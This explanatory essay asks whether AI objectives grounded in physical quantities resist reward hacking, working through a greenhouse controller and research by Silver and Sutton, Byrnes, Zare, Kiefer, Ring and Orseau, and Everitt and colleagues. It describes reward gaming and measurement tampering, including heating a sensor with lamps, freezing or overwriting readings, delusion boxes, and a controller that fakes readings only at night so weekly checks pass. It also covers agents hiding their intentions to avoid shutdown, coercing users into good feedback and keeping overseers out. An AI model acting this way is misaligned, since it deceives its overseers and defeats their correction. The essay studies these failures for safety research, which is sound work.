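# Does grounding an AI's objective in physical quantities stop reward hacking or move it to the measurement?

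## What are a grounded objective, reward hacking and the measurement boundary?

A grounded objective is a goal for an AI system that refers to a quantity or event in the world, such as a room's temperature, a building's electricity use, or whether a program passes its tests. Many AI systems instead learn from a preference-based objective, derived from people's judgements of their behaviour. Researchers have found that these systems often engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what their designers intended. Some researchers hope that objectives based on physical quantities will be harder to hack, since a persuasive answer does not change a room's temperature. Critics reply that the system receives only a reading of the temperature, which can be wrong.

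The score is the reward in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to maximize the total reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The designers write the function that turns events into rewards, and training pushes the agent towards whatever that function rewards, including things the designers did not have in mind.

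A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something designers care about but cannot score directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot whose designer notices that it uses more bleach when it cleans more. If the designer rewards the robot for using bleach, it may simply pour the bleach down the drain.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds its proxy from people's preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to maximise the reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original version.

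### A greenhouse at 21 degrees

Suppose a grower installs a controller that runs the heaters, vents, lamps and irrigation, and rewards it for every hour the air is at 21 °C. This target is sensible because air temperature is an important influence on leaf growth and flowering (Nemali, *Temperature Control in Greenhouses*). *GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024) presents a simulator for developing reinforcement-learning controllers of this kind.

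In one failure, the controller warms the temperature sensor while the air around the plants stays at 12 degrees. It can do this without access to any software. Greenhouse Management's *Getting the most out of sensors* warns that sunlight and high-pressure sodium lamps heat an unshielded sensor directly, so it reads above the true air temperature. A controller that can switch lamps on could discover this by trial and error. The nine-degree error is invented for this example. *Actively and passively aspirated temperature sensors* lists the factors that affect the real error, including the sensor's size and shape and the airflow over it.

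In the other failure, the sensor is accurate and the air is at 21 degrees, but the plants dry out because the reward has no term for water. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) makes the general point that heating, ventilation, carbon dioxide, lighting, crop response and running costs all act through the same climate system, so a controller has to do more than hold one variable near its setpoint.

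The grower loses the crop either way, but the two failures need different repairs. A shield around the sensor prevents the false reading but doesn't help dry plants. A reward for soil moisture would help the plants, but it would add a second sensor, and the controller might learn to wet that one.

### Two gaps

A little notation keeps the failures apart. Let U be the value of the outcome to the grower, q the physical quantity that the grower chose (the temperature of the air at the plants), m the reading, and f the function that turns a temperature into a reward. The controller receives f(m). Then

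f(m) − U = [f(m) − f(q)] + [f(q) − U]

The first bracket is the measurement gap, the difference between the reward given and the reward a true reading would have given. The second is the target gap, the difference between the reward for a true reading and what the outcome was worth. This split is only an aid to explanation. The right-hand side subtracts f(q) and adds it back, so the equation holds whatever the controller does and predicts nothing. It also assumes that U and the reward share a scale, which in practice somebody has to choose.

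To use made-up numbers, suppose f is 1 for an hour within half a degree of 21 and 0 otherwise, while U ranges from 0 for an hour that ruins the crop to 1 for an ideal hour.

| Hour | q | m | f(m) | f(q) | U | Measurement gap | Target gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm sensor, cold air | 12 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm air, dry plants | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
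| Sunlit sensor, mild air | 18 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |

The last row shows that the total can be small even when both gaps are large. The sun has warmed the sensor, the air is at 18, and we suppose the crop does almost as well at 18 as at 21. The two gaps nearly cancel, so the reward looks about right. The measurement gap in this row is not reward hacking, because the sun, not the controller, caused it. Wang and colleagues use a single "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy reward, which is the same total with the sign reversed. It differs between the first two rows only in size.

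The measurement gap is easy to compute in a simulator, because the programmer has access to q. For example, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adds a motion-sensor fault to a simulated robot. The fault gives the robot a bonus of ten times the contact force when it moves fast enough and hits the ground hard enough.

The experimenters score the robot by its reward before the bonus, so the measurement gap equals the bonus. A grower has no such score and can check the sensor only by taking another reading.

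The split between measurement gap and target gap also depends on how the designers define q. Metrology, the science of measurement, calls q the measurand. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* explains that the measurand is now defined as the quantity one intends to measure, so analysts must decide in advance what that quantity is. If a sensor hangs under the roof, far from the plants, and q is the air temperature at the plants, the sensor produces a measurement gap. If q is instead the air temperature at the sensor, the readings are perfect and the same problem becomes a target gap.

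### The measurement chain and its boundary

JCGM's *measuring chain*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, covers the path of a signal from a sensor to an output element. One of its examples runs from a microphone through an attenuator, a filter and an amplifier to a voltmeter. For an agent that learns from readings the chain has to extend as far as the reward, and it has to include the people who look after the equipment. In the greenhouse it looks like this:

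air at the plants (q) → sensor → wiring and converter → control software → stored reading (m) → reward function (f) → reward

At every arrow, the number can stop matching the air temperature. The agent can heat the sensor's metal while the air stays cold. The converter turns a voltage into degrees using a calibration constant, and changing that constant shifts every later reading. Control software often smooths the signal and fills in missing values. If it repeats the last good value whenever the sensor drops out, an agent can freeze the reading at 21 by cutting the sensor's power just after it reads 21. Anything with write access to the store can replace the reading.

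People affect the measurement at several points. The University of Massachusetts advises growers to check every thermostat at least once a year because thermostats lose accuracy over time. The grower first tests a good thermometer in ice water, then holds it next to the thermostat's sensor. This check closes gaps between the sensor's reading and the actual temperature, but it can also create one if a technician concludes from the controller's logs that an accurate sensor reads low.

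The last links come after the reading. Amodei and colleagues point out that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to come from something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with it. If the agent overwrites f, or the memory that holds its output, the reward it receives is no longer f(m). Using the actual reward in place of f(m) includes this difference in the measurement gap.

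The measurement boundary is the set of points where the agent's actions can make the reading differ from the quantity it measures. It depends on the agent as much as on the instrument. For a controller that can only open a heating valve, this set may be nearly empty. If the controller can also operate the lamps, the boundary includes the sensor, and if it can log in to the server, the boundary includes the data store. The attack surface is wider because it includes every way of raising the reward without producing the intended result. For example, letting the plants dry out while the temperature really is 21 degrees is part of the attack surface but doesn't cross the measurement boundary, because the reading is still accurate.

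### When people are the instrument

The same notation fits human preference, though imperfectly. Here q is the judgement people would give if they saw what the system did and understood it, and m is the reward model's score. Another chain connects them, running from what the rater can see to the rater's choice, the record of that choice, and the training of the reward model on many such records.

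*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an example of a break at the far end of this chain. The experimenters froze a finished reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score for the agent rose while the agent's actual game score plummeted. The chain can also break at the human rater, who plays the same role as the warm sensor. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites work in which RLHF made models more persuasive, so that human evaluators accepted incorrect answers more often.

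There is a target gap here too, because fully informed people can still approve of something that turns out badly for them. Air has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, but q here is what people would have judged under better conditions, and there may not always be a fact about that. Where there is none, the two gaps are harder to tell apart.

### Gaming and tampering

Leike and colleagues define reward hacking as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward, and they name two sources of loopholes. In reward gaming, the reward function is misspecified so that it rewards something undesirable, and the agent does it. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. It might alter the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation that the model scores, the model's code, or the machine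 register that holds the result. A better reward model can in principle fix gaming, but tampering may require more robust software and hardware instead.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides tampering by what the agent changes. The agent may change the reward function, for instance by rewriting its code or corrupting the feedback, or it may feed the function inaccurate information about the world, which the paper calls input tampering. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. The paper counts a change as input tampering if the agent has altered the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world beyond the range the designers intended. A robot can turn its head and change what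 its camera shows without leaving that range, but taping a picture of a diamond over the lens falls outside it.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as subverting several measurements so that a good outcome appears to have occurred when it has not. One of the paper's datasets consists of short programs in which a "vault" starts out with a diamond inside. The three measurements are the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness of any object in it, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". The paper calls a case a fake positive when all three measurements are positive but the diamond is gone. The definition requires more than one measurement, but the idea also applies to a greenhouse with a single sensor.

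These definitions overlap, and the warm sensor falls in the overlap. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering but describe input tampering as a kind of gaming, in which a corrupted input fools the reward function. Leike and colleagues count it as gaming when an agent arranges its surroundings to trick the reward model, and as tampering when it interferes with the model's observations, so a lamp pointed at a sensor could be either. Roger and colleagues classify measurement tampering as specification gaming, a broader term for satisfying the letter of an objective. It is least confusing to call the warm sensor tampering, because the agent has interfered with the instrument, and to keep "gaming" for cases like the dry plants, where the whole reward process works as built. Measurement tampering is then only one kind of reward tampering, since an agent can also tamper with its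 reward by rewriting f while every reading stays true.

Some cases are still hard to classify. In one of the fake positives from the diamond dataset, the thief takes the diamond and leaves behind a rock that is just as hard, while other code has replaced the routines that report shine and description. Those two readings are false, but the hardness reading is correct, because the hardest object in the vault really is as hard as a diamond. Roger and colleagues still count it as tampering because they want to know whether the diamond is there. If the designers had chosen hardness as their quantity, leaving the same rock would have been gaming.

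### Three candidate answers

People defend three answers to the question of what grounding does to reward hacking. One is that grounding eliminates it, which would require both gaps defined above to stay near zero however hard the agent optimises. An incorruptible sensor would close only the measurement gap. Theorems about when an agent can game a proxy are relevant to the other gap.

A second answer is that grounding has no benefit because it only moves reward hacking from the rater to the sensor, which a capable agent can fool just as easily.

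The third is that grounding moves reward hacking to a boundary that is easier to defend. An agent should need more effort, or more access, to make a thermometer's reading differ from the air temperature than to make a reward model's score differ from what people would think on reflection. A grower can shield a sensor, install a second one and lock the server room. Whether defences like these would work against a capable agent is an empirical question. Even if they do, the target gap remains. Replacing human judgement with physical measurements may also have widened it, since a person walking through the greenhouse would have noticed that the plants were wilting.

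## Who proposes grounded objectives, and what do they claim?

The best-known argument for grounded objectives is mostly about capability. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their actions, and much less from human text and ratings. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Richard Sutton presented the paper shortly after receiving the Turing Award, in a talk that appears on Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Silver has also started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, around the idea. Huang and Lin, writing as its investors in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system that learns everything from its own experience, with no pre-training.

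Silver and Sutton object to human ratings because an expert typically judges an answer or a proposed experiment before anyone has tried it. They call this prejudgement and argue that it limits performance, because an agent can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Their example of learning without this limit is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

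A grounded reward, in their sense, is a signal that comes from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant could be rewarded based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a science agent working on global warming based on carbon dioxide levels. The term covers much more than physical measurement, because people can supply grounded rewards too. If someone eats a cake and reports that it was tasty, the report counts as grounded, but an expert's opinion of the recipe does not.

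### How many of the signals are physical?

Silver and Sutton list 23 quantities that could serve as rewards, counting pleasure and pain as one. The list mixes several quite different kinds of quantity without grouping them.

| Kind | Entries in the list | What settles the true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | power, distance, speed, energy consumption, climate metrics, health metrics | The state of the world, whether or not anyone records it |
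| Institutional | cost, profit, sales, income, stocks, productivity, economic indicators, exam results | The rules and records of firms, markets, exam boards and statistical offices |
| Social | likes, visits | Other people's choices, as a platform counts them |
| Felt | hunger, pleasure/pain | A person's experience, usually as they report it |
| Dependent on the task | error rates, accuracy, success, efficiency, yields | Whatever standard the designer sets |

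Some entries could be classified differently, since "yields" might mean wheat or bonds, and "health metrics" might include a questionnaire as well as a heart rate. As sorted here, though, only six of the 23 are physical, and the argument that a system cannot get around a fact with words applies most clearly to those six.

Institutional quantities differ from physical ones because they depend partly on how they are recorded. A firm can raise this year's reported profit by spreading the cost of a machine over more years, without changing the machine. Changing the record of a length doesn't change the length. Exam results are somewhere in between. If an agent bribes an examiner to pass its student in Spanish, the type of failure depends on which quantity the designers chose. If they chose the mark on the certificate, the reading is true and the failure is a target gap. If they chose the student's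 command of Spanish, the exam was their instrument and the bribe opened a measurement gap.

Likes are easy to count accurately because each like is a click. But clicks from fake accounts count too, so even an accurate count is weak evidence that people liked the post.

In one of the paper's examples, Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent looking for stronger materials could learn from a materials simulator's figures for tensile strength. Tensile strength is a physical quantity, but the simulator computes it rather than measuring it. If the program has a flaw, the agent can earn a high reward for a material that would prove weak in a physical test.

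### A reward function that users adjust

A single signal would make a poor goal for a general assistant. Silver and Sutton instead sketch a reward function in the form of a neural network, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user asks for help with Spanish, it might return exam results. Feedback from the user along the way, such as how satisfied they are, adjusts the network.

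They describe this as a bi-level optimisation, meaning one optimisation inside another. They give it in words, but it can be put into symbols. Let s be the grounded signals, g the user's stated goal, and θ the adjustable numbers inside the reward function r. At the lower level the agent looks for the policy π that earns the most reward:

π(θ) = the policy that maximises the expected total of r(s, g; θ)

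At the upper level, the system looks for the reward function whose resulting policy gets the best feedback F from the user:

θ* = the θ that maximises the expected value of F(π(θ))

Suppose the fitness reward is 0.8 times a score for steps plus 0.2 times a score for sleep, with both scores between 0 and 1. A moderate routine scores 0.5 for steps and 0.9 for sleep, so it earns 0.58. The agent finds it can earn 0.82 by nagging the user into late-night walks, which raise the steps score to 0.9 and cut the sleep score to 0.5. The user is exhausted and reports low satisfaction. The upper level then changes the weights to 0.3 for steps and 0.7 for sleep. The moderate routine now earns 0.78 and the late walks earn 0.62, so the agent goes back to the moderate routine.

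The feedback corrected a target gap here because the user felt tired. It would help much less against a false carbon dioxide reading, because no user can feel whether the concentration is 420 or 430 parts per million. Their satisfaction therefore depends on the same instrument as the agent's reward.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton accept that the human feedback at the upper level can be treated as the agent's single overall reward, with the grounded signals as a means of maximising it. The objective therefore still depends on human judgement, and designers have to protect the user's feedback as well as the sensors. The benefit Silver and Sutton claim is that a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

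The paper's claims about safety are fairly modest. Silver and Sutton write that developers can often correct a misaligned reward function by trial and error. They suggest that if an AI were turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to people revising the goals they set each other when they notice someone gaming those goals, and add that this process offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

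Proponents of grounded objectives claim, as one safety benefit, that an agent learning from experience could find its way around malfunctioning hardware. It seems to me that the agent has a reason to do so only if the malfunction lowers its reward. If a greenhouse controller is rewarded for keeping the temperature at 21 degrees and its sensor sticks at exactly 21, the controller does best by leaving the sensor alone.

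### Specification gaming and the debugging loop

Within weeks, Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for this type of agent, published a long reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AI will probably rely on reinforcement learning, but denies that the proposed reward function could steer it. The reply is a forum post and was not peer reviewed, but most of it is argument that a reader can check.

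Most of his examples are cases of specification gaming. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the AI could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. That is a measurement gap, because the tracker counts steps nobody took. The AI could also force the user to exercise endlessly and stop them from switching it off. Those steps are real, so this is a target gap, and a better tracker would not help. If the reward includes the user's own feedback, the AI could force the user to give good feedback.

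These hypothetical cases assume an agent with a great deal of power over its user. They show that the reward function would reward such behaviour, but not whether or how soon training would produce an agent capable of it.

Byrnes adds a second problem, goal misgeneralisation. Many reinforcement-learning agents judge a plan with a learned value function, which estimates how much reward the plan will bring. The estimate comes from past experience, so it may be wrong for a plan unlike any the agent has tried. Usually the agent carries out the plan, sees the real reward and corrects its estimate, but the correction comes too late if the plan was to edit the reward function or copy itself elsewhere.

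He argues against correcting agents by trial and error, which he calls the usual agent debugging loop. Developers train an agent, watch what it does and, if they dislike the result, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. His example is an agent in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* that collected points by driving in circles while on fire. Developers could respond by adding rewards for passing waypoints along the course or by removing the objects that gave the agent points.

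Byrnes expects this loop to keep working for a good while and to produce impressive and profitable systems. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat its developers as an obstacle. An agent that wants to do X, and expects its developers to switch it off for doing X, has a reason to hide its intention until they can no longer stop it. Early warning signs may not help much, because developers would use the same loop to train them away.

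The upper level of Silver and Sutton's design is close to an automated version of this loop, so the objection applies to it too. An agent that can predict that complaints will change its reward function may have a reason to prevent them. Whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates future changes to its reward, a question covered by the theory of tampering incentives.

Byrnes also argues against the two-level design. He imagines an upper level that sets the weights on a hundred real-world signals. If every possible setting leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, he argues, it makes no difference how cleverly the system chooses among them. I think this is right if the premise holds, but the premise is very strong, and he supports it with examples and a challenge to propose a reward function he can't game, not with a proof. His argument also applies only to agents that optimise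 to the limit. For a weak agent, the choice of weights matters a lot, as in the late-night walks example.

One commenter objected that unsolved reward hacking would hold back capabilities too. An AI rewarded for research papers that look good will learn to write papers that look good but don't work. On this view, developers couldn't build very capable agents until they had largely solved specification gaming, and they could then use the solution for alignment. The commenter pointed to reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and noted that earlier successes such as AlphaZero came from board games, where developers can easily build an environment that an agent can't hack.

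Byrnes answered with a reward button. A person gives the AI a large project, such as earning a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money has been in the bank for a while and they are sure they won't regret it. The person doesn't need to understand how the AI did it, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This could train a very capable agent, if agents can learn from such rare rewards, and it would keep working until the agent could seize the button.

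He concedes that the button would not work for alignment research, because people disagree about which results in that field are correct and the agent would learn to produce convincing ones. The main question in the exchange is therefore how many valuable tasks have results that people can check afterwards. Commercial pressure should lead developers to remove hacks that spoil a product, but it gives them much less reason to look for hacks that leave the customer satisfied.

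### An energy equation in place of a reward

Zare (2026) goes further and proposes having no reward at all. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* describes RECLAIM, a design for a simulated ecology in which small neural networks compete for energy. In the abstract, he claims that this makes specification gaming against human intent "structurally impossible". The paper is a theoretical preprint, and he has not yet reported any experiments.

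Each network, or unit, starts with between 5 and 50 nodes and lives on a grid across which streams of data flow. At every step it predicts the data that will arrive next. Good predictions from few active nodes earn energy, while computing and merely existing cost energy. A unit with enough energy makes a mutated copy of itself, and a unit with none disappears. Energy changes according to this equation:

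E(t+1) = E(t) + αCV − βK − γ

Here V is the volume of data the unit processes, K is the amount of computation it does, and γ is a fixed cost of upkeep. The researcher sets α, β and γ. C is what Zare calls the compression ratio:

C = (V_in / V_repr) × exp(−Error)

V_in is the size of the incoming window of data, V_repr is the number of active nodes, and Error is the prediction error. The exponential is 1 for a perfect prediction and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. In an example with a window of 20 numbers, setting α and V to 1 makes the energy a unit earns equal to C.

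| Unit | Active nodes | Error | Energy earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good predictor | 5 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Poor predictor | 5 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Nearly empty network, poor predictions | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Nearly empty network, always predicts the average | 1 | 1 | 7.4 |

Zare anticipates that a unit might delete most of its network to shrink V_repr. He proposes setting upkeep higher than such a unit can earn. An upkeep of 1.5 is high enough for the unit in the third row, and the good predictor still survives as long as the deduction for its computing stays below 2.1.

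The last row is harder to fix. He specifies mean squared error for continuous data. If the data have a variance of 1, a unit that ignores its input and always predicts the average has an error of 1, so it receives 20 × exp(−1), or about 7.4. To starve it, the researcher has to set upkeep above 7.4. But that also starves a perfect predictor with five active nodes, which receives only 20/5 = 4. Only units with one or two active nodes could survive, whatever the size of the window.

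The researcher could fix this by, say, multiplying the error by ten. They would do so because they want units that compress data rather than guess the average, an intention the original equation failed to capture.

Zare thinks units could game the node count. A node counts as active only if its activation exceeds a threshold, which he insists must stay fixed. If the threshold could evolve, units would inflate their compression ratio by redefining what an active node is. He compares the fixed threshold to gravity, which organisms can't change by evolving. He also calls the ratio of window size to active nodes a "proxy" for compression, because the proper information-theoretic quantity would take too much computation.

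Fixing the threshold may not be enough. If nodes below it still pass on their signals, a unit could halve a node's activation, taking it below the threshold, and double the weights on its outgoing connections. The rest of the network would receive the same signal, but the count would drop by one. In the terms used for the greenhouse, the number of nodes doing work is the quantity and the count is the reading, so there can be a measurement gap even in a simulated physics.

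Zare accepts that the energy equation formally plays the role of a fitness function, the score by which ordinary evolutionary algorithms select. But he argues that a fitness function is like a teacher marking an exam, while the energy equation is like gravity, which acts on things without any purpose. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to fail once people optimise it, applies only when what someone measures differs from what they intend. Zare concludes that if nobody intends anything beyond survival, there is no such difference to exploit.

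This leaves out the designers' intent, but not writing down U, the value of the outcome to the designers, doesn't close the target gap. A river can't hack its terrain, as Zare puts it, but it can flood a town, which matters to the people who live there. The same problem affects his suggestion that an ecology could make harmful behaviour energetically unsustainable. The equation has no term for harm to people, so a unit loses energy through harmful behaviour only if that behaviour happens to involve more computation or worse predictions.

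Zare also has aims for the ecology. He hopes for specialised units, growing networks and eventually reasoning by analogy, and would be disappointed if it produced only simple survivors. He concedes that selection for viability may favour minimal strategies, such as memorising short patterns or sitting on an easy data stream. He hopes that feeding on each other's outputs will drive units to become more complex, but leaves this to future experiments. He also acknowledges that researchers would give up direct control over behaviour and that the framework doesn't guarantee safety. Anyone who wanted useful work from the ecology would have to select units for usefulness, and would need a way to measure it.

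### Motivation that is physically realised

Alex Kiefer, a philosopher at Monash University, attributes reward hacking to the agent rather than its objective. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) argues that we should expect reward hacking from a simulated agent because a simulation has no real motivation of its own. This different kind of grounding concerns whether the agent's desires are physical processes, and an agent could meet that condition while pursuing almost any goal.

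The argument starts from the physics of free energy, which for a system at temperature T is

F = U − TS

where U now stands for internal energy and S for entropy, roughly the variety of states available to the system. A system can lower F by reducing its energy or by increasing its entropy. Kiefer interprets the energy term as a set of constraints that play the part of a reward, and the entropy term as a separate drive towards variety and exploration. In a living thing, he argues, random physical fluctuations feed into what it wants. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations to keep its ones and zeros exact. The program's objective is then the only thing that moves a simulated agent, and the agent has no grounds for turning down an easy way to maximise it.

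He considers a milder remedy, giving an agent homeostatic goals. These reward it for keeping variables within a range, as the body does with temperature, rather than for pushing a number ever higher. He thinks this would help a little, and remarks that a "paperclip stabilizer" sounds less threatening than a paperclip maximiser. But he regards the idea as a digression because the fixed program remains. The greenhouse controller already has such a goal, and can still meet it by warming the sensor to 21 degrees.

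Kiefer himself discusses the most awkward evidence for his view, which is human beings. Humans are as physically realised as an agent can be, yet they take drugs to stimulate the brain's reward system, and he cites evidence that direct electrical stimulation can be addictive. He describes addiction as a pathology and claims only that entropic motivation rules out short-sighted reward hacking "as a rule". That is a claim about how often such hacking happens, but he gives no rate for living things or machines.

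Byrnes offers a rival explanation for the people who resist. He observes that many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, and he attributes this to the difference between reward and learned value. The drug would be rewarding, but the person's value function already assigns the plan a low value. This explanation doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and a digital agent with a learned value function could show the same pattern.

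Researchers could separate the effect of the objective from that of the hardware by comparing three versions of one agent, with the same goal, training and opportunity to corrupt its sensor. The first would have no drive towards variety. The second would have such a drive in software, using random numbers from an ordinary program. The third would run on thermodynamic hardware, in which physical noise itself represents the agent's uncertainty. If the second and third hacked equally often, and less than the first, the improvement would come from the objective rather than the hardware. Kiefer's account predicts that the third would hack clearly less often than the other two. The experimenters would have to match the agents for competence, because an agent that can't find the hack could be mistaken for one that avoids it.

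Even a clear result in Kiefer's favour would not assure designers that a system with real motivation would share their goals. Kiefer accepts that plankton count as deeply aligned with human beings on his account, because alignment in his sense means being the kind of thing that can have values at all, not sharing any particular value. A greenhouse controller with real motivation might lose interest in growing tomatoes as well as in fooling its thermometer.

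### Why thermometers can improve

I think the best argument for physical quantities is that people can correct errors in how they are measured. For example, people can improve a thermometer because there is a real temperature that its readings can get closer to. None of these proposals makes this argument, although Silver and Sutton come close. They argue that an agent trained only on human thought will inherit its mistakes, and that people escaped earlier mistakes about physics by making predictions and comparing them with what happened. The same reasoning applies to instruments.

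Temperature has many effects. As temperature rises, mercury expands, the electrical resistance of platinum increases, and surfaces give off more infrared radiation. Each effect provides a different way to build a thermometer. When two thermometers in the same well-stirred water give different readings, at least one must be wrong, and a third method or a known reference point often shows which. The ice-water test that growers use on their thermostats relies on such a reference point, because ice melts at 0 °C at ordinary pressure regardless of what the grower or the manufacturer believes.

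A reward model can't be checked against a fixed physical reference, the way a thermometer can be checked in an ice bath. Developers can compare its scores with the judgements of more raters, or of raters who have more time, but these are still human judgements and may contain the same mistake. If a persuasive wrong answer fools most people, asking more of them will confirm the error.

Some preferences can be partly checked, as when a person tries the cake. Some of the institutional signals also represent something real that can be tested, so a five-minute conversation in Spanish will expose a bought certificate. Physical quantities contrast most sharply with judgements that nobody can test by waiting to see what happens.

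This argument has an important limit for AI, because calibration was developed to deal with errors that don't respond to it. A thermostat drifts at the same rate whether or not anyone plans to test it, but an agent that gains from a false reading may behave differently during the test. If the grower checks the sensor every Monday morning, a controller that warms the sensor only at night will pass every check. The real temperature also affects the heating bill and the plants, so the grower might still catch the discrepancy, but someone has to look for those effects using instruments that the controller can't reach.

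## Why can a correct physical target still be hacked through its reading?

Suppose the grower has chosen the right quantity, and the plants do well exactly when the air around them is at 21 °C. The target gap is then zero, so any error in the reward is a measurement gap. The controller can still earn its reward without warming the air.

The air temperature affects what a learning algorithm learns only through the number the algorithm receives. That number also has other physical causes, such as the temperature of the sensor's metal, the voltage in a wire and the contents of a computer's memory. The agent's actions can change some of these causes, as the lamps change the temperature of the metal. An agent that maximises the number will therefore act on those causes directly whenever that is easier than doing the task.

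Whether the controller heats the air or just the sensor depends on running costs. If the reward has no term for fuel, both earn 1 per hour, and the controller has no reason to prefer either until a night so cold that the heaters can't bring the air to 21 degrees. Now suppose the grower deducts running costs from the reward, at 0.3 for an hour of heating the air and 0.05 for an hour of warming the sensor with a lamp. Heating the air then earns 0.7 per hour, and warming the sensor earns 0.95. The deduction makes the reward a better description of what the grower wants, but it also gives the controller a reason to falsify the reading.

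These steps apply to more than thermometers. A rater's approval also reaches the learner as a number with physical causes, some of which the learner can influence. This is why critics say that grounding moves reward hacking to the measurement instead of removing it. But each step can fail, and most of the theory on the subject is about when that happens.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines the extreme case in which an agent can falsify a reading without giving anything up. Its "delusion box" is a program that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes the program, which can replace any input from the world. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, and the outside world never has access to the program.

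They compare four agents based on AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with what it has seen. The agents differ in what they maximise and how far ahead they look.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it receives | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, where its observations define the goal | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
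| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to produce a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because output it has programmed tells it little about the world outside |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the argument gives a threshold. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having a delusion box, and r the average reward it expects without using one. If the box exists, using it earns 1 per step. If the agent leaves it alone, it earns r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. So the agent will use the box once

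P > P × r + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.7 from honest work will use the box by the time it is 77% sure the box exists, while one that expects nothing will use it by the time it is 50% sure. An agent that is better at the task needs to be surer before it cheats, but it can still gain from cheating unless it already expects the full reward.

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't help, because the agent still uses its observations to judge whether it has reached the goal. In the paper's set-up, the goal loses half its value with every step of delay. If the box can produce the right observations in two steps and honest work takes five, the goal-seeking agent will use the box when P exceeds 1/8.

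The knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designers intended, but it wouldn't be much use for running a greenhouse, because it might let the heating fail in order to see what happens.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue, for a simplified case, that the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if something changes the agent itself. It needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can still see the rest of the world and watch for threats. A controller that had falsified its thermometer reading might therefore have a strong reason to keep the grower out of the greenhouse.

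Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" and offer proofs only where they can. No computer could run these agents exactly. The agents can also use the delusion box without effort, so the results don't show how an agent would behave if producing a false reading took effort.

### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats false readings as a fact about certain situations. Each state s of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes:

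observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

In many states C changes nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C turns every true reward into 1. The paper also treats the boat in *Coast Runners* as corruption, although the game counted its points accurately, so the term covers both gaps. For a grower with a correct target, the true reward is f(q), and the corruption is exactly the measurement gap.

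The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. It first supposes that the designers can rule nothing out, so that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then for every policy π,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy

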